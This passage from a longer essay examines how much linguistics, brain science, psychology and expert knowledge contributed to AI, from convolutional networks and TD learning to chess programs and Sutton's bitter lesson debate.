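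In their reply, *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023), Jordan Kodner, Sarah Payne and Jeffrey Heinz pointed out that children learn language from several orders of magnitude less data than these models, which is what Chomsky wanted to explain. They compared studying the models to learn about human language with studying aeroplanes to learn how birds fly. They also argued that a scientific theory must explain as well as predict, and that we need a theory of what people know to judge whether a model matches them. In another reply, Roni Katzir objected that the models fail to distinguish what is likely from what is grammatical.

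BabyLM has weakened the objection about data but not removed it. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that in early May 2026 the best English minimal-pair score on the challenge's leaderboard was 80.75%, from a model trained on about 100 million words. That is close to what GPT-2 achieved with far more text. *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) reports that such models also learn a wide range of grammatical constructions, including some that look identical on the surface. But they only partly learn the rules for questions such as "What did she say he bought?", where "what" is the object of the distant verb "bought". They also do much worse than children at detecting when a speaker is being uncooperative, for instance by saying too little.

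Some linguists accept part of Piantadosi's criticism. In *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?* (2024), Cristiano Chesi, who works in Chomsky's tradition, writes that linguists in that tradition need to state their theories more precisely and test them on a shared set of data. Computational linguists have worked this way since treebanks came into use.

Chomsky and others have said that language models learn real languages no more easily than ones people supposedly could not learn, and so reveal nothing about human language. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They altered BabyLM's English text by shuffling words, reversing parts of sentences, or putting a verb's ending four words after the verb, then trained small GPT-2 models on the ordinary and altered versions. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently.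 Tim Hunter replied in 2025 that the comparison didn't test linguists' main claim, which is that human grammar depends on phrases, not on counting words. The "possible" language in the verb experiment put the ending right next to the verb, which requires no knowledge of phrases. The results therefore refute the claim that these models learn every language equally well, but they don't show that the models prefer the kind of rule that linguists say people use.

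Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, who both worked on that experiment, argue in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* that the models can inform questions about how people learn and process language but do not replace linguistic theory. Replying to critics in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026), they reject the assumptions that a system that learns statistics from strings of words must be as limited as the old word-counting models, and that the models of 2026 are the best evidence linguists will ever get. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) argues that a model that arrives at a linguist's abstraction on its own offers some support for that abstraction. This is convergence in the sense used earlier, and linguistics is the field that benefits.

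In *Natural Language Processing RELIES on Linguistics* (2024), Juri Opitz, Shira Wein and Nathan Schneider list six areas in which engineers still need linguistics: resources, evaluation, low-resource settings, interpretability, explanation and the study of language. Hardly any of these involves writing grammar into a model. Linguists select and annotate text, design tests that reveal particular failures, and provide terms for describing what a network has learned. Their knowledge can enter a system more directly when a language has little text, as most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages do, because a dictionary and a descriptive grammar may be the largest resources available.

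## What did brain science and psychology give to vision, reinforcement learning and chess?

Brain science contributed more to computer vision than to reinforcement learning or chess. Brain recordings from cats inspired the layout of the convolutional network, which was the standard design for recognising objects for years, although the network's most useful assumption did not fit the recordings. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, grew partly out of psychologists' work on animals, and its link with dopamine was discovered later. Research on how chess masters think contributed very little to the programs that beat them.

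### From cat cells to convolutional networks

In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats. For about a month they used spots of light and made almost no progress. Then one cell fired "like a machine gun" as they slid a glass slide with a black dot into their apparatus. Hubel (1981) recalls in *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978* that the cell was responding to the faint shadow of the glass's edge, a straight line at a particular angle, rather than to the dot.

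In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) sorted 303 cells into 233 "simple" and 70 "complex" cells. Each simple cell had a region where light increased firing, next to one or more regions where light reduced it. Many responded best to a narrow bar of light, and tilting the bar by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually greatly weakened or abolished the response. Complex cells also preferred lines at a certain angle, but the line could fall anywhere within a larger area. They proposed that a complex cell collects signals from several simple cells that prefer the same angle at slightly different positions.

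A row of six brightness values shows how this could work. Suppose each simple cell doubles the brightness at its own position, subtracts the brightness on either side, and outputs 0 if the result is negative. For the row 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, the four cells with two neighbours give 0, 2, 0, 0. Moving the bright line one place to the right gives 0, 0, 2, 0. A complex cell that passes on the largest of these values gives 2 both times, so it detects the line despite small shifts. Uniform light gives 0 everywhere, and real simple cells also barely responded to it.

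Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, turned this scheme into a computer model, hoping both to build a machine that recognised patterns and to get a clue to how the brain does it. His earlier network had treated the same pattern in a new position as a different pattern. In *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980), he alternated layers of "S-cells", which detect features, with layers of "C-cells", which tolerate small shifts, and repeated the pair several times so that later cells responded to larger and more complicated shapes. He knew that some experiments already contradicted a strict hierarchy, and he hypothesised further stages beyond those Hubel and Wiesel had described.

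The neocognitron learned from unlabelled patterns. Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, kept its alternating layers but trained them on labelled digits from American postcodes. They used backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts all of them to reduce it. After training on 9,840 digits, the network misclassified 3.4% of a separate test set. To bring its error rate on handwritten digits down to 1%, it had to reject 9% of them as too uncertain.

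Much of this success depended on using the same filters at every position. The first layer had four groups of 576 units, and each unit looked at a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. All the units in a group shared the same 25 weights and one adjustable constant, so training had to set only 104 numbers for the layer, instead of the 59,904 needed if each unit had its own. The whole network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 adjustable parameters, few enough to estimate from fewer than 10,000 digits.

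### Where did the identical filters come from?

Gershman points out that Hubel and Wiesel's own data contradicted this assumption. Simple cells responded to areas that varied widely in size and shape, and in 1974 Hubel and Wiesel showed that these areas grow larger away from the centre of gaze. Identical filters everywhere would not produce that pattern. Gershman concludes that the recordings inspired convolutional networks, but that one of the networks' most valuable features was biologically implausible from the start.

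The variety of shapes is weaker evidence for this than the change in size. A convolutional network can have many kinds of filter, as long as it repeats each kind across the image, so its design is compatible with finding some cells with symmetrical flanks and others with lopsided ones. The design is incompatible with the growth in size away from the centre. Fukushima's paper doesn't cite that study.

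Fukushima admitted that it was "not known" whether real connections stay identical as they develop. To support the idea that they do, he cited experiments on fish and amphibians. When surgeons removed half of the tectum, a visual area of the brain, nerve fibres from the whole retina regrew into a compressed but orderly map on the remaining half. In Asian Scientist's *The Maverick Who Gave Machines The Gift Of Sight*, Fukushima says this regrowth inspired the way his network keeps its shared connections. So biology influenced the feature that Gershman calls implausible, though the experiments showed only that fibres keep their order, not that their connections have equal strengths.

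Le Cun and colleagues justified shared weights without appealing to biology. They argued that a feature detector useful in one part of an image is likely to be useful elsewhere, and that distortion can move a feature from its usual place. They credited the technique to a 1986 paper on backpropagation. Anyone who thought about the geometry of images could have made the same argument, so the case for neuroscience rests mainly on the layout, in which layers that detect local features alternate with layers that blur their position. Le Cun and colleagues called these alternating layers "reminiscent" of the neocognitron. This borrowing is well documented and was useful.

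More detailed borrowings did not always last. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the ImageNet competition by a wide margin with a large convolutional network. In one step, strongly active units damped the activity of their neighbours, an effect they compared to inhibition between real neurons. They reported that this step reduced the error rate by one to two percentage points. Two years later, Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman tested a deeper network with and without the step and found no improvement. In 2017, Hassabis and colleagues still listed a similar operation among the hallmarks of neural computation in the best convolutional networks.

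Even the convolutional layout became less necessary as datasets grew. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google cut images into patches and gave them to a transformer, which has far fewer built-in assumptions about images. Trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, it was a few percentage points less accurate than comparable convolutional networks. Trained on up to 300 million, it matched or beat them. Built-in assumptions should become less useful as data accumulate, even when they are correct.

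### Learning from the next prediction

Psychologists had studied reward learning since the time of Ivan Pavlov, whose dogs learned to salivate at a signal that food was coming. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals learn from surprise. If a light already predicts food perfectly and a tone is added to it, the animal doesn't learn to associate the tone with food, because it already expects the food.

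Their rule worked on whole trials and could not explain second-order conditioning. Suppose a dog has learned that a light means food. An experimenter then plays a tone before showing the light, without giving any food. The dog starts to respond to the tone too, although food has never followed the tone.

Temporal-difference (TD) learning explains this by letting one prediction learn from the next. It gives each situation s a value V(s), which estimates the total future reward, and updates that value after every step:

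V(s) ← V(s) + α × [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is the reward received, s′ is the next situation, α is the learning rate, and γ makes later rewards count for less. The part in square brackets is the prediction error. Say the light has a value of 0.8, the tone has a value of 0, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9. When the light follows the tone, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0 = 0.72, so the light alone raises the tone's value to 0.072.

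TD learning is useful to engineers because rewards often arrive late. If a program loses a game of backgammon after 60 moves, the result doesn't show which moves were bad. With TD learning, the program can correct its estimate of a position as soon as the next position looks better or worse than expected, without waiting for the end of the game.

### Did the algorithm come from psychology?

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto published a model of conditioning in 1981 and a fuller one, based on temporal-difference (TD) learning, in 1990. Both drew on largely the same experiments. Gershman argues that if those experiments had been a powerful source of inspiration, one might have expected the finished algorithm in 1981. Between the two models, Sutton and Barto worked out what problem a reward-learning machine has to solve. The 1990 model was a minor variant of an algorithm Sutton had developed to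 decide which earlier events deserve credit for a reward. Gershman therefore says that animal learning inspired TD learning only "in a fairly weak sense", and that biology played very little part.

The 1981 model already adjusted its associations according to how its prediction changed from one moment to the next, and it could account for second-order conditioning. But it didn't clearly define the quantity to predict. So the experiments may have supplied a large part of the idea, and engineering turned it into a general method. Inspiration can take several years to produce a finished algorithm, and that delay seems a poor reason to discount it.

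Neuroscience, broadly defined, arguably also helped start Sutton and Barto's work on reinforcement learning. They began it in 1979 to explore the ideas of Harry Klopf, who had proposed that individual neurons behave as if they were seeking pleasure. Zador and colleagues write that insights into behaviour and neural activity "directly inspired" reinforcement learning, citing Klopf's 1972 report and Edward Thorndike's much older animal experiments. They also cite the 1997 paper that linked TD learning to dopamine, but it appeared nearly a decade after Sutton had worked out the theory.

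But engineers might well have found something similar without studying animals. In 1959 Arthur Samuel of IBM described a checkers program that adjusted its evaluation of a position to better match its evaluation of later positions. In 1960 the engineers Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff published essentially the same error-correcting rule that psychologists know from Rescorla and Wagner's later work. Psychology seems to have given Sutton and Barto a good problem and some of the solution, while neuroscience contributed little beyond Klopf's speculation.

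The dopamine findings fit the rule closely. Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys that received fruit juice after a signal. At first the neurons fired when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned what the signal meant, the neurons fired at the signal instead. If the juice didn't come, firing dropped at the time it was due. This drop matches the negative prediction error in the earlier example, where leaving out the dog's food after the light gives 0 − 0.8 = −0.8.

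*NeuroAI and Beyond*, the 2026 research agenda, notes that dopamine signals have since turned out to be more varied than a single prediction error. It also says that three ideas from neuroscience have "become concrete" in reinforcement learning. The first is that dopamine neurons encode a range of possible rewards, not just the average. But Marc Bellemare and colleagues published a learning algorithm that did this in 2017, three years before neuroscientists reported evidence that dopamine neurons in mice do it.

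The other two ideas, about the prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus, also came from machine learning before neuroscientists used them to interpret the brain. In 2016, Jane Wang and colleagues trained networks that learned how to learn from reward, and two years later they proposed that the prefrontal cortex works in a comparable way. In 1993, Peter Dayan described the "successor representation", which stores the situations likely to follow the present one. It became prominent as a theory of the hippocampus in 2017.

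### Attention, replay and rectified units

Reviews of brain-inspired AI often credit neuroscience with smaller inventions as well. What the inventors wrote supports some of these claims better than others.

Hassabis and colleagues' claim is well supported for one kind of attention. In 2014 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues built a network that processed one part of an image at a time and selected where to look next, and they introduced it by describing how people concentrate on parts of a scene. But the attention in today's language models comes from work on machine translation. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced it in 2014 because earlier translation networks had to compress every sentence, however long, into a list of numbers of fixed length. Their network could use the relevant source words for each word it produced.

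Bahdanau recalled that the idea for the attention mechanism came partly from translation exercises at school, in which the eyes move back and forth between the two texts, and that Bengio suggested the word "attention" late in the writing. So an observation about human behaviour did help, but it came from personal experience rather than a laboratory. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, justified the design by its speed, parallel computation and ease of connecting distant words. The record supports about as much as Zador and colleagues themselves claim, which is that brain attention "loosely inspired" these networks.

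Experience replay has a stronger connection with the brain, though the order of events complicates the link. In 2015 DeepMind's deep Q-network learned to play Atari games from the images on the screen. It stored past moments of play and trained on random samples of them instead of long runs of nearly identical frames. In one test on the game Breakout, the system scored about 317 with replay and 10 without it.

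Long-Ji Lin introduced experience replay for reinforcement learning in 1992, mainly to get more use out of experience that was hard to collect. Hassabis and colleagues write that theories of memory "directly inspired" the method, but the theory they describe was published by James McClelland and colleagues in 1995, too late to have inspired Lin. In that theory, the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and replays them to the slower-learning cortex. DeepMind credited Lin for the method in its first paper on the Atari system, in 2013. In the 2015 version, it called the method "biologically inspired" and cited both Lin and the brain research, so the theory may have influenced DeepMind's decision to use replay.

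A rectified unit passes positive values on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Fukushima used one in the neocognitron, where a cell's output stood for its rate of firing, which cannot be negative. This motivation was clearly biological, but it did not lead directly to modern practice, since Le Cun and colleagues used a smooth S-shaped function in 1989. When Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton revived rectified units in 2010, they derived them mathematically as an approximation to many copies of a simpler unit. A year later Xavier Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Yoshua Bengio argued that rectified units were closer to real neurons than the usual alternatives, and showed that they worked as well or better. Krizhevsky and colleagues then adopted them because they made training several times faster. Biology and engineering both seem to have contributed, and their shares would be hard to separate.

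### Chess masters and chess machines

Chess is a useful comparison because psychologists studied expert players while engineers were trying to build programs that could beat them. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud about a position. The best players considered better moves than weaker players but did not look much further ahead. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position for five seconds and asked them to reconstruct it. A master could put about 16 pieces back in place, and a beginner about four. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master's advantage almost disappeared. Chase and Simon concluded that masters recognise familiar groups of pieces.

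These findings suggested that a program should examine only a few promising moves. Mikhail Botvinnik, an electrical engineer and three-time world champion, spent decades trying to write such a program. His system, Pioneer, looked for pieces to attack, traced the paths by which other pieces could reach them, and considered only moves that helped or hindered the attack. It solved some difficult endgame studies by examining a few hundred positions at most, but it never became a competitive player.

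Botvinnik had to describe how a master selects moves, and masters can't fully report how they do it. A program that ignores an important move also has no way to recover. David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University had written a successful program that examined only plausible moves. In 1973 they replaced it with one that examined every legal move to a certain depth, and a later version won the world computer chess championship in 1977.

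IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining more than 100 million positions a second. It also contained a great deal of human knowledge, including openings prepared with help from grandmasters and about 8,000 features for evaluating positions. Almost all of this knowledge was about chess, such as the danger of an exposed king, rather than about how people think. Even the chess knowledge eventually became unnecessary. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, removed the last of its hand-written evaluation in 2024 and now judges positions with a neural network.

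DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games and lost 6. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, because its network had learned which moves were worth considering. This looks like the selective thinking that de Groot described and Botvinnik tried to write down, but AlphaZero learned it without a psychologist's input. Brain science did contribute indirectly, because AlphaZero's network was convolutional.

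Thomas McGrath and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, later showed that they could predict many human chess concepts from the network's internal activity, such as which side had more valuable pieces and whether a player was threatening checkmate. These concepts became easier to detect as training went on, although the network was never trained on human games. In a further study, researchers extracted less familiar concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, who then solved related positions better than before.

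### The best case for neuroscience, and recent models

Counting borrowed mechanisms may underestimate what brain science gave AI. Hassabis and colleagues point out that neuroscientists and cognitive scientists were the first to appreciate what backpropagation implied for understanding intelligence. In the 1980s, when most AI researchers were writing programs that manipulated symbols, this group worked on networks of simple units because the brain seemed to work that way. Their networks solved only small problems for many years, and a researcher judging by engineering results alone could reasonably have given up. Believing that the brain was a network was a reason to continue. That reason may be neuroscience's most important contribution to AI, though its effect is hard to measure.

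Hassabis and colleagues also give some examples where the inventors themselves credited brain science or psychology. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues, several of them at DeepMind, wanted a network to learn a new task without forgetting an old one. They cited evidence that the brain protects important connections between neurons, and they penalized changes during training to connections that mattered for the earlier task. The formula came from Bayesian statistics, but the paper presents the biology as part of the motivation from the start.

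Zador and colleagues argue that the brain is a more relevant model for AI researchers than a bird is for an airline, because AI researchers often want to match human or animal abilities. Planes are not meant to fly through a forest and land gently on a branch, but someone who wanted a machine to do that should study birds. This is their reply to the familiar objection that engineers don't study birds to build better planes, and they add that the pioneers of aviation did study them. They also suggest that a shortage of people trained in both neuroscience and AI may explain why decades passed between Hubel and Wiesel's discovery and practical convolutional networks. However, labelled images and computing power were also scarce for most of that time.

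The argument shows that brains could be useful, but not that recent findings about them have been. *NeuroAI and Beyond* lists perceptrons (early learning networks), convolutional networks, reinforcement learning and attention as examples of major advances, and the newest of these is about a decade old. Its introduction traces such advances to specific findings, but the paper later criticizes engineers for using neuroscience "at the level of loose metaphor rather than specific mechanism".

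Developers' descriptions of leading models support the same conclusion. In its 2025 report on Kimi K2, then among the strongest models with openly available weights, Moonshot AI justifies the design by training stability, efficient use of data and the cost of running the model. Kimi K2 uses only about 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each piece of text, which resembles the brain's sparse activity, but Moonshot AI chose this for performance and cost. There is no well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 of a leading language model gaining a new mechanism directly from a recent brain finding. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish few details of their strongest models' designs, so they could have used such a mechanism without disclosing it.

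Researchers have made more explicit claims of brain inspiration for smaller models. In June 2025 Guan Wang and colleagues at the company Sapient Intelligence presented the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, whose slow and fast modules were based on the different timescales of brain activity. It had only 27 million parameters and scored about 40% on a set of abstract visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-1. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size and found that it did nearly as well. Most of the benefit came from repeatedly revising the answer. In October Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung kept the revision, dropped the biological justification and used a single network with 7 million parameters, which scored about 45%.

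## Why did some kinds of human knowledge pay off and others not?

Human knowledge helped most reliably when data could correct it or when it defined what counted as a right answer. Knowledge that designers fixed in advance helped mainly while data were scarce. Richard Sutton gave the best-known account of this pattern. He drew on psychology in his work on reward learning, but he thinks engineers should stop building their ideas about the mind into machines.

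### What the bitter lesson claims

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computing power are the most effective in the long run, by a large margin. Computing power keeps getting cheaper, so within a few years researchers have much more of it, and methods that can use it outperform the others. But researchers tend to plan as if they will always have the same amount, in which case adding human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve a system.

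Sutton names search and learning as two kinds of method that seem able to use almost any amount of computation. Search examines many possible moves or answers, and learning adjusts a system from data or experience. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. In each, he says, built-in human knowledge helped at first and pleased the researchers, but progress then levelled off, and the breakthrough came from scaling up search or learning.

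He doesn't claim that human knowledge is useless or can never be combined with computing power. The two "need not run counter to each other", but in practice they compete for researchers' time, and hand-built knowledge tends to complicate a system in ways that make extra computing power harder to use. He also doesn't claim that every system improves when it is made bigger. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), a thesis on efficient network design, describes how the essay nevertheless became associated with the slogan "Scale Is All You Need".

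Sutton oversimplifies some of this history. Harpy met the targets of ARPA's 1970s speech competition with hand-written rules, and statistical methods won only later, although Sutton writes that they won the competition. His claim that built-in knowledge "always helps in the short term" also has counterexamples. Botvinnik's chess program never became competitive, and copying the ear's lower sensitivity to some frequencies made speech features worse.

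He also lists convolution among the few ideas that modern vision systems keep, but lists symmetries among the things researchers should leave machines to discover. These positions are in tension, because convolution builds in a symmetry by treating a shape the same way wherever it appears in an image.

### Brooks's reply

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that people had designed convolution to handle objects anywhere in the frame, and he thought making a network learn this from scratch would make training enormously more expensive. He also thought networks lacked knowledge they needed. One network trained for driving mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, a mistake people avoid because they know stop signs are red. More labelled images might fix this, but the people who collected and labelled them would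 be supplying the knowledge, so Brooks called it "sleight of hand" to say that such systems succeed without human knowledge.

Later work partly answered his point about convolution. Vision transformers start with fewer assumptions about images but can learn to handle shifted objects. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) cites a finding that, after training, they can do this more consistently than convolutional networks, whose processing steps introduce small errors.

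Brooks is right that labels carry human knowledge, but he goes too far in calling them "just as much building knowledge in" as a hand-designed stage for judging colours. Designing that stage requires a theory of colour vision, whereas anyone who can recognise a stop sign can label one.

More broadly, he wanted researchers to count the data, energy and human ingenuity that a system needs. He noted that computers in self-driving cars used about 2,500 watts, while a brain uses 20. He also warned that chips were improving more slowly. AI companies have largely made up for this by buying many more chips. That confirms that the approach is expensive, but not that it stops working.

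### Do language models fit the lesson?

Large language models use enormous computing power to learn from what people have written. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked whether they followed the bitter lesson. Sutton said that in one way they did, because they used massive computation. But they were also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", and he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. If that happened, language models would be another example of the mistake described in the bitter lesson.

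Patel suggested that human text could be a good prior for later learning from experience, and pointed to models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is closer to planning, whereas a machine has to learn about the physical world by acting in it. He also denied that text gives a model a prior at all. He argued that a prior is a first guess at the truth, and that predicting what people would say doesn't test whether they are right.

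This last argument seems too strong. If a model trained on text is then rewarded for correct proofs, the rewards provide the test, and the text has plainly given it a useful first guess. Sutton's better argument is historical. He agreed that starting with human knowledge didn't have to be bad in principle, but said that in practice it always had been, perhaps because people became locked into it. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by imitating human games. The next year AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing itself, beat that version 100 games to 0.

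In the same interview, Sutton used psychology to defend learning from experience. He said that psychologists find prediction and trial-and-error learning throughout the animal kingdom, but no basic process of imitation. The bitter lesson is about the *contents* of minds, such as people's ideas about space and objects, and is compatible with using knowledge of how animals learn. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Sutton set out to build a system that learns in real time on about 20 watts, the same power that Brooks had given for the brain.

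He also said that the lesson was an observation about one 70-year period and need not hold for the next 70. Knowing why learned systems overtake experts helps us judge where the lesson should hold.

### How much data is an expert worth?

Suppose a system needs one number, such as the average delay between two sounds, measured in units that give single observations a variance of 1. An expert's estimate is off by 0.1, so its squared error is 0.01 no matter how much data anyone collects. A team that instead averages n observations has an expected squared error of 1/n. That is ten times the expert's error with 10 observations, equal to it with 100, and a hundredth of it with 10,000.

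If the team knows roughly the likely size of the expert's error, it can do better by combining the expert's opinion with the data. An opinion with a typical squared error of 0.01 is worth 100 observations, so the team should give it a weight of 100/(100 + n) and the data the rest. The expected squared error is then 1/(100 + n).

| Observations | Expert alone | Data alone | Both, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
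| 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.0091 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.00091 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000099 |

With 100 observations, combining the expert's knowledge with the data halves the error. With 10,000, it improves on the data alone by about 1%, which hardly justifies hiring the expert.

The weighting works only if the team estimates the expert's accuracy well. If the team believed the expert was off by only 0.01, it would treat the opinion as worth 10,000 observations. After collecting 10,000 actual observations, it would still give the expert half the weight, and its squared error would be about 0.0025, or 25 times what it would be using the data alone. An adjustable prior held with too much confidence can therefore act like a fixed rule for a long time.

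Advice also stays useful longer when the expert is more accurate. An expert's estimate that is off by 0.01 is about as accurate as one computed from 10,000 observations, and no amount of data can improve on an estimate that is exactly right.

Wilson demonstrates something similar with curves. He fitted data with a simple curve, using powers of x up to 2, and a flexible one, using powers up to 15. He then fitted the flexible curve again with a penalty that grew for higher powers, so that it stayed simple unless added complexity improved the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. On three problems, the penalised curve did at least as well as the other two at every dataset size.

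### Which knowledge lasted

Hand-written rules for sounds resembled the expert's fixed value, in that more recordings could not correct a mistaken rule. Hermansky, who wanted recognisers to use more knowledge of hearing, admitted in his 1998 article that statistical systems had won partly because the knowledge of speech was "at best incomplete and sometimes outright wrong".

Adjustable structure did better because designers had to decide less in advance. A phonetician could propose that neighbouring nasal sounds matter, and IBM's program would use the suggestion only if the recordings supported it. Designers of convolutional networks decided that filters should repeat across an image but left the filters themselves to be set by training. Such structure still contains some error, or at least limits what a system can learn, so with enough data engineers could often do without it. Pronunciation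 dictionaries, for example, became optional.

Labels lasted longer because they are the observations in the example, so adding more of them reduces error instead of competing with what the system learns. But more labels help only if the labellers' mistakes are independent. IBM hoped that its amateur parsers' mistakes would cancel out, as mistakes do when they point in different directions. If every labeller is off by 0.1 in the same direction, the squared error never falls below 0.01, even with a billion labels.

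Whether shared human habits count as mistakes depends on the task. In Go, the rules determine who wins and human moves are only guesses at good play, so those moves were no longer needed once a program could generate unlimited games. In speech recognition, what a competent listener hears nearly defines the right answer, so human labels are hard to replace in tasks like this.

Measures of success last for a related reason. Data can show that a system scores badly, but they can't easily show that the score rewards the wrong thing, so a bad measure may stay in use as long as a good one. *Natural Language Processing RELIES on Linguistics* cites a machine translation study in which professional translators ranked the systems correctly and crowd workers did not. Engineers who relied on the crowd workers' rankings could have improved their scores for years while choosing the wrong systems.

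### Cases that fit badly

Large datasets do not always displace knowledge of hearing. OpenAI trained the first Whisper models on 680,000 hours of speech and still used mel bands, which are based on human hearing. A large network can compensate for a slightly wrong scale, so replacing the mel scale would probably bring a small gain and take computing and engineering time. Its survival in large systems shows that it does little harm, but not that it still helps.

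Languages with little data only partly fit the theory. Expert knowledge should help most with these languages, but using the correct phoneme inventory for Archi at first made recognition worse, and preparatory phoneme training helped more with Chinese than with Tatar. The simple example leaves out the difficulty of fitting knowledge into an existing system, and it leaves out models already trained on other languages. Such a model already has a prior learned from data, and the linguist has to improve on that prior.

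In 2024 researchers tested how well language models could translate a language for which they had little more than one linguist's grammar book. The models could translate to some extent after reading it, but the largest model did considerably worse than a linguist who also started without knowing the language and read the same book. Even the models' partial success depended on the expert knowledge in the book.

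*Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023) complicates the theory further. The researchers gave networks a tendency to learn certain artificial languages, then trained them on English. This tendency helped most in small networks trained on little English and in large networks trained on a lot. The researchers suggest that it had to adapt to real language before it could help, and that large networks needed more data to adapt it.

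The strongest exception comes from physics. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained networks to predict the forces between atoms. If a molecule rotates, the forces rotate with it. Networks with this symmetry built in had an advantage over ordinary networks that grew as data and computing power increased. Training an ordinary network with a penalty for breaking the symmetry didn't bring the same benefit. On a different physics problem, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, also found that symmetric networks did better at every computing budget they tested, though ordinary networks trained on rotated copies of the data could learn from as few examples.

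These results count against Sutton's advice to leave symmetries out, but they are less encouraging for anyone who wants to build in psychology. The rotation rule describes molecules rather than people's ideas about them, and it is exact, like the expert who is never wrong, while facts about human cognition are seldom that precise.

Data can also go out of date. *Epistemic Compression* (2026) argues that the bitter lesson applies to stable settings and that simple methods containing domain knowledge win when conditions keep shifting. In the worked example, if the true number changes after every 50 observations, the team never has 100 relevant ones, so an expert who stays within 0.1 always wins, though the expert has to keep up with the changes too. Sutton draws the opposite conclusion from much the same premise. He thinks the world is too large and varied for anyone to supply the right knowledge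 beforehand, so a machine must keep learning while it works.

### What would have happened otherwise?

The theory explains much of the record, but nobody can rerun the history with the same computers and different ideas. New systems usually had more data, more computing power and less built-in knowledge than the old ones, so the effects of these changes are hard to separate. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialised and general models, criticises most of this debate as conducted "by assertion and isolated demonstration". Sutton's essay still influences planning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses its examples to support the view that computing power drives progress in AI.

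The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from computer vision. By the early 2020s, many researchers believed that transformers had overtaken convolutional networks because they had fewer built-in assumptions about images. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy et al., 2020) seemed to support this view. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) then added the transformers' other design choices to a standard convolutional network, one after another. The resulting network competed well with transformers, so dropping convolution could not fully explain their lead.

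Later, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, trained convolutional networks on about 4 billion labelled images. The best reached 90.4% accuracy on ImageNet after about 110,000 hours of chip time. A transformer that needed an estimated 120,000 hours on the same type of chip had reached 90.2%. They concluded that their work "reinforces the bitter lesson", since data and computing power mattered more than the choice between two sensible designs. But the result also counts against Sutton's claim that built-in knowledge eventually holds systems back, because the convolutional design, which was inspired by recordings from cats, did no visible harm even at 4 billion images.

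Experiments like these show whether a component helps, but not whether engineers would have found it without the science. Le Cun's argument for repeating a useful filter across an image didn't depend on research into cats' vision, so somebody would probably have invented convolutional networks anyway, perhaps years later. In that case, brain science deserves credit for the years it saved. Independent inventions, such as Widrow and Hoff's error-correcting rule, are some of the best evidence on this question.

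Unpublished failures distort the record as well. Suppose 20 teams try the same brain-inspired idea, which does nothing, and each has a 5% chance of seeing a convincing improvement by luck. On average, one team will see an improvement. If only that team publishes, the idea will appear to have worked every time anyone tried it. Hermansky asked speech researchers to report efforts that fell short and discuss why.

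Researchers can also claim biological inspiration for a method after it has been invented. DeepMind described experience replay as biologically inspired in 2015, but that description alone gives a misleading idea of where the method came from.

### Looking for convergence instead

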